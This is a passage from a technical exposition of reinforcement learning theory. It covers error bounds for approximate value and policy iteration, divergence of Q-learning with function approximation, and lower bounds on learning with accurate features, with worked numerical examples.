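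The remedy works on other problems because value iteration estimates the return from following the recent policies in order, newest first. Each round picks the best action given the previous estimate, which came from the previous policy's actions. The resulting value can be a poor estimate of the return from following the newest policy forever.

When the cycle contains many policies, TVₖ₋₁ is within about γη/(1−γ) of the cycling policy's true value. By the geometric series, it is also within about γη/(1−γ) of V*. The policy's loss is therefore at most the sum of these distances, about 2γη/(1−γ).

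For a cycle of m policies, the bound is

loss ≤ 2γη/((1−γ)(1−γᵐ)).

At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of η falls from 19,800 with one policy to about 2,070 with ten and 312 with a hundred. It approaches 198 as the cycle gets longer. In *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, Lesner and Scherrer (2018) proved that these factors are exact too. For each m, they modified the chain so that the bad action carries the agent m−1 states up. The agent then takes m−1 moves to come back down and arrives just as the cycle restarts, when the newest policy selects the bad action again.

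Cycling takes more memory because the agent has to store m policies. With policy iteration, training must also change so that each round estimates the value of the cycling policy instead of the latest one.

*Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar guarantee for a stationary policy, using a more cautious form of policy iteration. The algorithm changes the action in a state only if the new action's estimated advantage over the current one is more than 2η. If every estimated action value is accurate to within η, each change is an improvement, so the policy never gets worse. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the loss falls to at most 5η/(1−γ), which is 2.5 after about 530 rounds when γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005. But the algorithm needs η as an input, and its estimates must be that accurate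 for every policy it evaluates. It also needs more memory than ordinary policy iteration, by a factor of about the effective horizon.

### Tasks with a fixed number of steps

Some tasks end after H steps, with no discounting. The agent then learns a separate value function for each step, working backwards from the last. Suppose each of these is within η of its Bellman update. The error can be η at the last step, 2η at the step before, and Hη at the first step. A greedy choice loses at most twice the error at its step, so the total loss is at most

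2η(1 + 2 + … + H) = H(H+1)η.

This bound is of order H² times the per-step error, just as the discounted bound is of order 1/(1−γ)² times it. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) uses the looser bound 2H²η, which is almost twice as large for long tasks. For H = 100 and η = 0.005, the looser bound equals 100, the largest loss possible when each reward is between 0 and 1.

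The quadratic bound is correct but loose. An agent with a separate value function for each step already follows a non-stationary policy, so the argument for cycling applies here too. The estimate at the first step is within Hη of both the optimal value and the value of the policy the agent follows, so the loss is at most 2Hη, or 1 in the example. Scherrer and Lesner took the idea of non-stationary policies from Sham Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis, which contains a linear bound for finite horizons and a quadratic one for discounted problems.

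### Do the worst-case constants predict typical performance?

Reaching the bound on the chain requires errors of the right sign at two specific states in every round, and both states must shift by one from each round to the next. Ordinary training errors are unlikely to follow that pattern.

*Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) refines the geometric series to account for where errors occur, bounding the final error at each state-action pair separately. An error made j rounds before the last one is weighted by γʲ and by the probability of reaching the place where it occurred, under either the optimal policy or the sequence of greedy policies. In the chain, that probability is 1 for the errors that matter. When transitions are random, an error at a single state has less influence.

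Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. If the errors along a fixed path had size η and independent random signs, their discounted sum would typically be about 7η at γ = 0.99, compared with a worst case of 100η. Real errors cancel less than this because the maximum in the Bellman update tends to select overestimates.

Experiments also suggest that the bounds are often too pessimistic. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in practice, a few rounds of policy iteration bring most of the improvement. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compared several algorithms on about 800 randomly generated problems with 50 to 200 states. Each value estimate was a noisy linear fit with one parameter for every ten states. Standard approximate policy iteration had the most variable results and tended to do worst on average, while cycling through 30 policies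 did nearly as well as the best algorithm. The differences nearly disappeared in problems where each action had many possible outcomes. The theory was therefore a reasonable guide to which algorithm would do better and when the choice would matter.

Still, bad results can occur without an adversary. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, built a variant of the chain with 200 states in 100 pairs. The algorithm must give both states in a pair the same estimates. Staying costs more in one state of the pair than in the other, and an ordinary least-squares fit averages the two, so staying looks better than it is in half of the states.

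In Russo's simulation with γ = 0.99, policy iteration found an optimal policy in its second round, but then lost it and ended up alternating forever between two bad policies. On long enough chains of this kind, the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to increase its reward, reached the optimum with the same pairing of states. Russo designed the problem to be difficult, but the errors come from a standard fitting procedure.

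The skipper's problem wasn't designed to reach any bound. Its per-round errors still accumulated to the theoretical maximum, but the loss stayed far below its own bound. With the final estimates, the skipper stays at the poor ground and loses 2.5, while the bound for a per-round error of 0.219 in Q is about 44.

The effect of repeated errors depends heavily on whether they change from round to round. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose actions using a weighted sum of many past Q estimates instead of only the latest one. In its analysis of value iteration, the per-round errors enter the bound through a moving average, so errors that vary in sign can cancel. Heavier averaging slows convergence. For a related method, *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) gives a bound that depends on a weighted average of the errors and grows only linearly with the effective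 horizon.

On the chain, averaging would remove almost all of the error, because each state receives +η in one round, −η in the next, and nothing after that. Averaging would not help the skipper, because the function class cannot represent the target for staying at the rich ground, so the estimate falls short by the same amount in every round.

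## Does learning with function approximation keep the error bounded?

The bounds for repeated errors hold the per-round error η fixed. With function approximation, η can grow along with the estimates, and then nothing limits the final error. This can happen even if the function class contains the true values and the representation error ζ is therefore zero.

### A two-state example that diverges

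John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published the standard example in 1996. It has two states and no choices. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as θ and the value of state 2 as 2θ, where θ is its only adjustable parameter. Setting θ = 0 gives the true values exactly.

In each round, the agent computes a target for each state and fits a new parameter θ′ by least squares. Both states lead to state 2, so both targets are 2γθ, and the agent minimizes

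(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)².

The minimum is at θ′ = 6γθ/5, so each round multiplies the parameter by 6γ/5, which is more than 1 whenever γ exceeds 5/6. A parameter that starts at 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 rounds with γ = 0.9, and to about 30 million with γ = 0.99.

The example has no noise, and the agent updates both states in every round. But the fitted value of state 1 always falls short of its target by 0.8γθ, so η grows in proportion to θ. No fixed η exists, so the bound of η/(1−γ) on the final error is useless.

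### Why the fit undoes the contraction

The Bellman operator T multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A least-squares fit projects the target onto the function class by picking the function with the smallest mean squared distance from it. Projection never increases the mean square, but it can increase the largest value. The table below shows one round with θ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The true values are zero, so the entries are also the errors.

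| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| After the least-squares fit | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.71 |

The Bellman update reduces the largest error but increases the mean square error. The fit then reduces the mean square error but increases the largest error. After the whole round, the new estimate is 1.08 times the old one, so the error grows by 8 per cent in both measures and in any other norm. Xi, Garcia and Momčilović (2025), in *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make the general point that a Bellman update followed by a projection need not be a contraction in any norm.

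Minimizing the largest error in each fit does worse in this example, even though that is the error T shrinks. It gives θ′ = 4γθ/3, which diverges when γ exceeds 3/4.

Some researchers therefore assume convergence separately. In *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026) study value functions for problems such as routing and scheduling. They add an assumption under which the rounds converge, and report evidence that it holds in practice.

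### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

Whether learning diverges also depends on how much of the data comes from each state. If state 1 makes up a fraction w of the data, each round multiplies θ by γ(4−2w)/(4−3w). With γ = 0.9, learning diverges once state 1 exceeds a third of the data, and with γ = 0.99, 4 per cent is enough. An agent that follows the process leaves state 1 immediately and never returns, so almost all of its data come from state 2 and the factor is close to γ.

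Data are off-policy if they come from a different policy than the one the agent is trying to evaluate. Rawat attributes divergence to the combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad. Removing any one of them repairs the two-state example:

- Without bootstrapping, the targets are observed returns. These are all zero, so the first fit gives θ = 0.
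- Without function approximation, each state has its own entry, and the largest error shrinks by a factor of γ in every round.
- Without off-policy data, state 1 disappears from the fit and θ shrinks by a factor of γ.

Rawat uses the same reasoning to explain the success of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. The program used bootstrapping and function approximation, but it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

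Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows a different way that learning can diverge. In the version Rawat describes, five outer states all lead to an inner state, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, and the agent updates all six states equally often. The value estimate is w₀ + 2wᵢ for outer state i and 2w₀ + w₆ for the inner state, so all six estimates share the weight w₀.

Suppose the outer estimates are 3, the inner estimate is 12, and γ = 0.99. The target for the outer states is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so every outer update raises w₀, which also raises the inner estimate. With a step size of 0.01, one pass over the six states raises the outer estimates by about 0.80 but raises their target by 0.87, so the gap between them widens. For small steps, the weights diverge if γ exceeds 14/15.

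Baird's seven weights can represent any values for the six states, so an agent that fitted the targets completely in each round would reproduce the Bellman update exactly and converge. Q-learning diverges here because it takes only a small step towards each target, and the steps interfere through the shared weight.

Conversely, *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a two-state example in which complete fits multiply the parameter by about −4 in every round, while the average Q-learning update reaches the correct answer in one step. A convergence proof for one procedure therefore does not carry over to the other.

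Baird's remedy was to reduce the squared Bellman residual by gradient descent. Rawat notes that this converges, but to a different solution. According to *Analysis of Control Bellman Residual Minimization for Markov Decision Problem* (2026), such methods remain stable when function approximation destroys the contraction, but they are often less efficient and harder to use when the agent must learn from samples.

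### Approximators that average

Geoffrey Gordon showed in 1995 that value estimates cannot diverge with one family of approximators. With these, the agent stores values for some representative state-action pairs and estimates the value of every other pair as a fixed weighted average of the stored values, with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. Grouping similar states, interpolating on a grid and averaging over nearest neighbours all work this way.

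Such an averaging step A is a non-expansion, so it never increases the largest difference between two value functions. T followed by A is still a contraction, and the estimates converge to a single function Q̂ with Q̂ = ATQ̂. Since TQ* = Q*, its error satisfies

‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≤ ‖ATQ̂ − ATQ*‖ + ‖AQ* − Q*‖ ≤ γ‖Q̂ − Q*‖ + ‖AQ* − Q*‖.

If A leaves every function in the class unchanged, the last term is at most 2ζ, and therefore

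ε ≤ 2ζ/(1−γ).

For these approximators, a small representation error ζ guarantees a bounded final error, but at γ = 0.99 the bound is 200ζ. Under Singh and Yee's bound on the loss, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 then requires ζ to be at most 0.00025.

In the two-state example, the divergence comes from how the agent fits the functions θ and 2θ, not from the function class itself. If the agent stores the value of state 2 and estimates state 1 as half of it, the approximator is an averager, and learning converges for every γ below 1. If the agent instead stores the value of state 1 and doubles it to estimate state 2, the weight is 2, and learning diverges for every γ above 1/2. Averaging rules out this kind of extrapolation, which is also its main limitation, because no estimate can lie outside the range spanned by zero and the stored values.

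*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends the idea to infinitely many coefficients. One map turns the coefficients into a value function, and another compresses its Bellman update back into coefficients. If neither map can increase the largest difference between two inputs, there is again a unique solution. When an agent learns from a single trajectory, its uniform error relative to this solution shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n after n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. More data cannot remove the remaining distance between the solution and Q*, which comes from the representation.

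One of Wang's applications trains only the output weights of a neural network whose other layers are frozen. The amount of data it needs depends on how many different activation patterns the neurons have, so a very wide network need not be hard to train if many of its neurons respond alike.

### Evaluating a policy on its own data

Learning is also stable if the agent evaluates a fixed policy π with a linear model, using data from π itself. The Bellman operator for π, T^π, uses the action π takes at the next state instead of the best one.

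Let μ be the long-run frequency of each state under π, and let ‖·‖_μ be the root-mean-square norm weighted by these frequencies. If the current state has distribution μ, so does the next state. Averaging over next states therefore cannot increase the μ-weighted distance between two value estimates, and T^π multiplies that distance by at most γ. A least-squares fit Π to on-policy data cannot increase the distance because it uses the same weights. Repeatedly applying T^π and then Π therefore makes the estimates converge to a function V̂ that satisfies V̂ = ΠT^πV̂.

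The errors V̂ − ΠV^π and ΠV^π − V^π are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

‖V̂ − V^π‖²_μ = ‖V̂ − ΠV^π‖²_μ + ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖²_μ ≤ γ²‖V̂ − V^π‖²_μ + ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖²_μ.

Rearranging gives Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound:

‖V̂ − V^π‖_μ ≤ ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖_μ / √(1−γ²).

At γ = 0.99, the error is at most 7.1 times that of the best fit, compared with a factor of 200 for averaging. However, this bound applies only to the average error. If the best fit has an error of 0.01, the average error is at most 0.071, but the error could still be 7.1 in a state that accounts for one visit in 10,000.

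The result also concerns V^π, not Q*. To improve on π, the agent has to compare the actions π usually takes with ones π seldom or never takes, and the agent has the least data on those.

### When linear Q-learning converges

Q-learning is harder to analyse because its target uses the greedy action, which changes with the parameters. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gave a condition under which Q-learning converges with a linear model and a fixed exploration policy. For every linear combination of the features, the mean square over the actions in the data must be at least slightly more than 2γ² times the mean square over the greedy actions. This must hold whichever parameter vector defines the greedy actions.

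A later correction replaced the γ² in the original theorem with 2γ², which made the condition stricter. If the features have the same size for every action, the corrected condition can hold only for γ below 0.71, an effective horizon of about three and a half steps. Melo and colleagues accept that practical problems will rarely satisfy it.

Lee and Lim offer a less demanding test. For any fixed choice of greedy actions, the average update multiplies the parameter error by a matrix, and this matrix can change when the greedy actions do. The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the fastest rate at which any sequence of them can make the error grow. If it is below 1, the average updates converge exponentially fast to a unique solution.

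The two-state example has only one matrix, a single number, and with small steps the test gives the exact threshold, 5/6. In general the test is conservative, because it covers every sequence of matrices, including many that the algorithm would never produce. The matrices also depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent usually doesn't know.

### Near-greedy exploration keeps the parameters bounded

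Meyn (2024), in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the parameters of linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent explores using a modified softmax policy. Researchers had long and widely believed that ruling out divergence required changing the algorithm or making strong assumptions. Under this policy, the agent takes an action from a fixed random distribution with probability ε_x. Otherwise it draws an action from a softmax distribution, which strongly favours actions with high estimates. Once the parameter vector is longer than 1, the agent divides the estimates by the vector's length before applying the softmax, so its preferences don't become stronger as the parameters grow.

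Apart from standard conditions on the features and on the random policy, the theorem requires a sufficiently strong preference for high estimates and

ε_x < (1−γ)² / ((1−γ)² + γ²).

The threshold comes from two opposing effects on the parameters, which stay bounded if the inward pull is stronger than the outward push. If the agent always took the action that appears in its target, its data would be on-policy, which would pull large parameters back with a strength proportional to 1−γ. Random actions create a mismatch that can push them outwards with a strength of up to γ√(ε_x/(1−ε_x)).

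The agent may take a random action only about once in 82 steps at γ = 0.9, and about once in 9,800 steps at γ = 0.99. This limit is awkward because learning also needs data on actions that currently look bad.

The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. Meyn ran Q-learning on a version of Baird's example with seven states, two actions and 14 parameters. With γ = 0.99, the parameters diverged when 50 per cent of the actions were random but remained stable when 5, 10 or 20 per cent were. With γ = 0.95, they remained stable even at 50 per cent.

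Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, added a rate for the same kind of exploration. They bound the expected squared length of the parameter vector by a constant plus a term that depends on the starting point and fades with time. This term fades as a power of t if the step size falls like 1/t, and faster than any power if the step size falls more slowly. In their test on Baird's example, with 10 per cent random actions and γ = 0.99, the parameters stayed small in all ten runs of about 1,500 steps.

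The constant can be enormous. Its main term grows with the fourth power of the number of state-action pairs and is inversely proportional to β², where β is at most 1−γ if the feature vectors have length at most 1. With 100 states, 10 actions, rewards of at most 1, and γ = 0.99, the formula in the proof gives a bound above 800 million on the typical length of the parameter vector, even in the most favourable case, although the true values are at most 100. The actual parameters will usually be far smaller, but the bound is too large to be of practical use as a guarantee about ε.

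### Bounded estimates can still be wrong

Meyn's theorem also shows that the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution. A solution is an estimate that stays the same after a Bellman update followed by a least-squares fit. Previously, solutions were known to exist only in special cases. The theorem does not show whether the solution is unique or whether Q-learning converges to it.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, answered the first question with a problem that has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimizes costs. Its model has two features, one of which is Q*, so the model can represent the true values exactly. Q-learning still has two stable solutions when the agent explores almost greedily. One is close to Q*. The other puts nearly all the weight on the wrong feature and estimates the cost of the best action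 in one state at 8.5, when the true cost is 2.9.

The final error there is 5.6, although ζ is zero. The greedy policy takes the wrong action in that state, and the agent incurs a penalty of 6.6 instead of 2.9. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point chosen so that about half the runs would end near each solution. They suggest training several times and keeping the parameters that perform best.

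With completely random exploration, the equation in this problem has only one solution, Q*, and Q-learning finds it from every starting point. Near-greedy exploration guarantees bounded parameters but creates the bad solution. Random exploration doesn't always work, however. In a one-parameter example in the same paper, it can leave the equation with no solution, or with two solutions and a region from which the parameter diverges. Minimizing the squared Bellman residual doesn't avoid the problem either, because with near-greedy exploration this objective also has two local minima in the two-state problem.

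### Policies that never settle

The agent's policy determines its data, the data determine the estimates, and the estimates determine the next policy. This loop can go round forever.

Suppose there is one state, and only the immediate reward matters. Action a earns 1 and action b loses 1. The agent estimates a's value as θ and b's value as 2θ. If it has been taking only a, the best fit is θ = 1. This gives b an estimated value of 2, so the agent switches to b. The best fit is then θ = −0.5, which gives estimates of −0.5 for a and −1 for b, so the agent switches back to a. The parameter alternates between 1 and −0.5 indefinitely.

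Small steps don't fix this, because the parameter θ then hovers around zero. The agent takes action a about two-thirds of the time, so its average reward is 1/3 instead of 1. Any negative θ would give the right policy, and the agent would find one if its data contained both actions equally often.

Kenny Young and Richard Sutton (2020) studied such cycles and showed that the same mismatch can also make learning converge to the worst policy that the approximation allows. Aditya Gopalan and Gugan Thoppe (2022) analysed linear Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the greedy action except for an occasional random one. The greedy action changes abruptly when the parameters cross certain boundaries, and the updates on the two sides of a boundary can push the parameters back and forth across it.

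Smoother policies help only up to a point. Melo and colleagues proved that SARSA, a variant of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, converges if the policy changes slowly enough with the parameters. The guarantee fails as exploration fades, because the policy approaches the greedy one, which changes abruptly. Mehta and Meyn showed that Q-learning with a single parameter always converges to one of finitely many solutions under Meyn's exploration conditions. The theory does not rule out estimates that cycle forever with two parameters, or even more complicated behaviour with more than two.

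### Penalties, target networks and truncation

Adding a penalty on large parameters to the least-squares fit can prevent divergence. With γ = 0.9, adding slightly more than 0.2 times θ′² to the mean squared error stabilizes the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example. But Xi and colleagues point out that such penalties effectively reduce the discount factor. In a one-state problem with a reward of 1 at every step, the same penalty changes the estimate from the correct 10 to 3.3.

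Deep Q-networks compute their training targets from a target network, a copy of the parameters that stays frozen for some number of steps before the agent replaces it with its current parameters. The trouble in Baird's example was that the target moved during a fit, and freezing the copy prevents this. But if each fit runs to completion, the procedure amounts to repeated least-squares rounds, and in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example each round still multiplies θ by 6γ/5.

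Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-learning*, therefore combine the target network with truncation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1−γ), so the algorithm clips the target network's estimates to the range [−1/(1−γ), 1/(1−γ)] before computing the targets. They prove that this stabilizes linear Q-learning, even when the agent learns from a single trajectory, provided its exploration policy keeps trying every action in every state. The number of samples needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε², as in tabular Q-learning, until the error reaches a floor set by the function class. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) places this result within a general theory of noisy updates, but still describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood.

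The error floor can be high. With γ = 0.9, the algorithm clips estimates at 10. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, starting from θ = 1, θ grows by 8 per cent per round until the estimate for state 2 reaches the limit. From then on both targets are 9, and θ settles at 5.4, which gives estimates of 5.4 and 10.8 for two states whose true values are zero. Starting at exactly zero would avoid this, but any small disturbance to θ would grow to the same size.

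Chen, Clarke and Maguluri proved that the error floor disappears if the function class is Bellman complete, as a tabular class is. In this example the class contains the true value function but not the Bellman updates of nearby value functions, and truncation leaves an error as large as the highest value any policy could achieve.

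## Is a representation that is accurate everywhere enough for efficient learning?

In several of these examples, the function class contained the true values, but the algorithm failed to find them. A better algorithm might find them, but it would still need data. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the amount needed can be exponential in the length of the task, even if the representation error ζ is small and the learner knows all the transition probabilities.

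In their setting, an episode lasts H steps, its total reward lies between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The learner knows d numbers, called features, for every state-action pair. It also knows that some weighted sum of the features is within ζ of the true value at every pair. This holds for Q* and also for Q^π, the action values of any policy π. In some problems of this kind, finding a policy that loses at most 1/2, with probability 0.9, takes on the order of

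min( |S|, 2^H, exp(dζ²/16) )

episodes, where |S| is the number of states. The last term reaches 2^H when ζ is of order √(H/d). For H = 50 and ζ = 0.1, this takes about 55,000 features, and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵.

The hard problem is a binary tree. At every step the agent goes left or right, and exactly one of the 2^(H−1) states at the bottom gives a reward of 1. The learner may know the whole tree except where that reward is. No other reward helps locate it, so without features the learner can only search the bottom states one by one, and accurate features do not help.

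### Hiding one good action among k

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduces the argument to a single decision. One of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, without noise. A learner that tries the actions in random order finds the good one after (k+1)/2 tries on average, and no method has a lower average in the worst case.

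Each action gets a feature vector of length 1. In d dimensions, at most d such vectors can be exactly orthogonal, but far more can be nearly orthogonal. Whenever d is at least 8 ln(k)/ζ², there are k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −ζ and ζ. If these are the feature vectors and action i is the good one, using its own feature vector as the weights makes the estimate for action i exactly 1 and every other estimate within ζ of 0.

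So the representation error is at most ζ no matter which action is the good one. But the features are also the same in every case, so they contain no information about which action is good, and the learner still needs (k+1)/2 tries on average to find it. With 10,000 features and a million actions, ζ can be as low as 0.105, and the search takes about 500,000 tries.

Du and colleagues use the same kind of features for the states of their tree. Random unit vectors work, so almost any choice of features makes the tree hard. The result also applies to any function class that contains the linear functions, including neural networks. Du and colleagues point out that the features often come from the last layer of a network, where d is large, so even a small ζ can exceed √(H/d).

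A greedy policy depends only on how the actions are ordered, so a learner could represent the policy instead of the values. The same paper shows that learning can still take exponentially many episodes, even if a linear function of the features ranks the best action first in every state by a clear margin. If the learner can watch an expert who follows the optimal policy, simple imitation needs only polynomially many episodes.

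### Least squares on well-chosen actions

The search is so long because the learner's loss must be close to ζ. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a loss of order ζ√d is allowed, the learner needs only slightly more than d tries, regardless of the number of actions.

Write φ_a for the feature vector of action a. Its true reward is φ_a·θ + Δ_a for some weights θ, where |Δ_a| ≤ ζ. The learner picks a small set of actions, gives each a weight ρ(a) so that the weights add up to 1, tries each action once, and fits θ̂ by weighted least squares. With G = Σ ρ(a) φ_a φ_aᵀ, the error in the fitted weights is

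θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) Δ_a φ_a.

For any action b, tried or not, the linear part of the prediction is therefore wrong by at most

ζ Σ ρ(a) |φ_bᵀ G⁻¹ φ_a| ≤ ζ √( Σ ρ(a) (φ_bᵀ G⁻¹ φ_a)² ) = ζ √( φ_bᵀ G⁻¹ φ_b ).

The inequality holds because an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. The last expression depends on which actions the learner tries. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of weights keeps φ_bᵀG⁻¹φ_b at or below d for every action b. If a bound of 2d is enough, the learner needs at most 4d ln(ln d) + 16 actions.

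The true reward of b differs from its linear part by up to another ζ. The uniform error of the fitted estimate is therefore

ε ≤ ζ(1 + √(2d)),

and by the first half of Singh and Yee's proof, the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε, or 2ζ(1 + √(2d)).

With ζ = 0.001 and d = 100, the learner makes about 630 tries and loses at most 0.03, whether there are a thousand actions or 10³⁰. But the final error can be 15 times the representation error, even though the data contain no noise and the fit is exact.

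The factor √d arises because small errors on the actions the learner has tried can add up to a larger error on one it hasn't. Suppose there are d = 100 features, and the learner tries 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each action gives a reward of 0.001, although the best linear approximation predicts 0. For an action whose features all equal 0.1, the fitted model predicts 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01, which is ten times the representation error. Trying that action would reveal the mistake, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ actions of the form (±0.1, …, ±0.1), and the learner can't try them all.

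No method can avoid this growth for all features. For any target loss δ above ζ, Lattimore and colleagues give features for which a learner needs at least ½ exp( (d−1)ζ²/(8δ²) ) tries, if there are enough actions. With d = 1,000, this lower bound is about 2 × 10¹³ tries for a loss of 2ζ, 530,000 for 3ζ, and 74 for 5ζ. Least squares guarantees a loss of 91ζ with about 7,700 tries. The constants in the two results don't match, but in both the transition to a manageable number of tries occurs at a loss of order ζ√d.

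Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem. If the learner trains on n random actions and then predicts the rewards of further actions from the same distribution, its mean square error is of order d/n + ζ². With enough data, the average error is close to ζ, with no factor of √d. But if the learner chooses the action with the highest estimate instead of drawing one at random, it can select the action whose reward it overestimates most.

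### When a small error means the features are informative

The negative and positive results seem to conflict on whether accurate features are enough. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) reconciled them by considering the product ζ√d.

Hiding one good action among k with nearly orthogonal features requires ζ√d to be at least √(8 ln k), which is about 10.5 for a million actions. When ζ√d is at most 0.01, Van Roy and Dong's learner finds an action that loses at most 1/4. It always tries the action whose predicted value varies most across the weight vectors still consistent with the data, and it needs at most 3d ln(1 + 1/(dζ²)) tries. For ζ = 0.001 and d = 100, ζ√d is 0.01 and the learner needs at most about 2,800 tries.

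Adding random features reduces the error ζ, even though they contain no information about the rewards. With d random features, the error shrinks like 1/√d. A small error is therefore evidence that the features are useful only if it is much smaller than the same number of random features would achieve. If a few features give a small error, they must be informative.

Neither result as stated applies when ζ√d is between 0.01 and 10.5. The condition ζ√d ≤ 0.01 is a simplification, and the positive result extends some way into this range. The range widens as the number of actions grows, because hiding one good action among more alternatives takes more random features.

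For the bounded-error assumption, this means that a representation error of 0.1 could be excellent with five features and worthless with 50,000.

### From one decision to many

Lattimore and colleagues extended the method to discounted MDPs, using a simulator that can start from any state-action pair. The learner chooses a small core set of pairs in the same way as before. It then runs approximate policy iteration, estimating each policy's values with a linear fit to average returns from the core pairs. The final loss is of order

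ζ√d/(1−γ)²,

and the number of simulated steps is of order d/(ζ²(1−γ)⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither depends on the number of states or actions.

If the averages are accurate, the per-round error η is about ζ(1 + √(2d)). With ζ = 0.001 and d = 100, η is about 0.015, three times the level at which the standard bound becomes uninformative for γ = 0.99. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10, in a problem whose values go up to 100, requires ζ to be about 0.00003.

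The result assumes that the action values of every policy, including poor ones, are within ζ of a linear function. The algorithm has to evaluate every policy it produces before reaching a good one, so a small error for Q* alone isn't enough.

The confident policy iteration of Weisz and colleagues changes an action only when the estimated advantage is large enough. It reduces the loss to order ζ√d/(1−γ), without the square in (1−γ)² that Lattimore and colleagues had believed could not be improved. In the example, no policy can lose more than 100. The standard bound is about 300, while the bound for confident policy iteration, 5η/(1−γ), is about 7.6. Cycling through recent policies is less suitable here because the assumption covers stationary policies, and the values of a non-stationary policy may be much further from linear.

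Their planner also works with a more limited simulator, which can return only to states it has already visited. They proved that guaranteeing a loss of smaller order than ζ√d/(1−γ) takes exponentially many queries, even with an unrestricted simulator. The factor √d and one factor of the effective horizon are therefore unavoidable for planning under this assumption.

### When only a few features matter

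The factor √d disappears if a few of the features are enough to approximate Q*. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) assumes that k of the d features approximate Q* to within ζ at each step, though the learner doesn't know which k. The paper's algorithm has a loss of about 2Hζ, plus terms that more data can make as small as desired. The algorithm needs no simulator, and the assumption covers only Q*.

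Solving the last step first and working backwards fails because the error can double at each step, so after ten steps it could be about a thousand times ζ. A method that needs accurate estimates for all actions cannot avoid this doubling. Even with a single feature, estimating every action's reward to within less than 2ζ, with probability 0.95, can require trying 90 per cent of the actions.

The algorithm instead keeps a finite list of candidate weight vectors for each step. At each step it picks the candidate that predicts the highest average value in the states it reaches. It then follows the resulting policy and compares the predicted values with the observed rewards plus the predicted values at the next step. If the average discrepancy at a step is too large, it deletes the candidate used there, but it never deletes the most accurate candidates.

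For fixed k, the number of samples is polynomial in d but can still be enormous. With two relevant features out of 100, H = 10, and tolerances of 0.001, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The paper's lower bound applies directly to the bounded-error assumption. If the only feature is an estimate of Q* with uniform error ζ, the greedy policy loses at most 2Hζ. Even starting from this estimate, a learner needs at least 0.1 × T × 2^T samples in the worst case to guarantee a loss below Hζ/(2T) with probability 0.9, for any T up to H/2. This is about 2 million samples for T = 20 and 6 × 10¹⁵ for T = 50.

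The hard problem divides the episode into blocks of T steps. In each block, only one of the 2^T possible action sequences earns a reward, and that reward is ζ. The same estimate is within ζ of Q* no matter which sequences earn the rewards, so it doesn't help the learner find them.

### Exactly linear values can still be hard to learn

All the lower bounds so far rely on a positive ζ. If ζ is zero and the learner faces a single decision without noise, d well-chosen tries are enough to determine the rewards of all actions. In a longer task with an exactly linear Q*, knowing Q* at d well-chosen state-action pairs would likewise determine it everywhere. But the agent can't observe Q* directly. The return after a state-action pair is an unbiased sample of Q* only if the agent behaves optimally from then on, which is what it is trying to learn.

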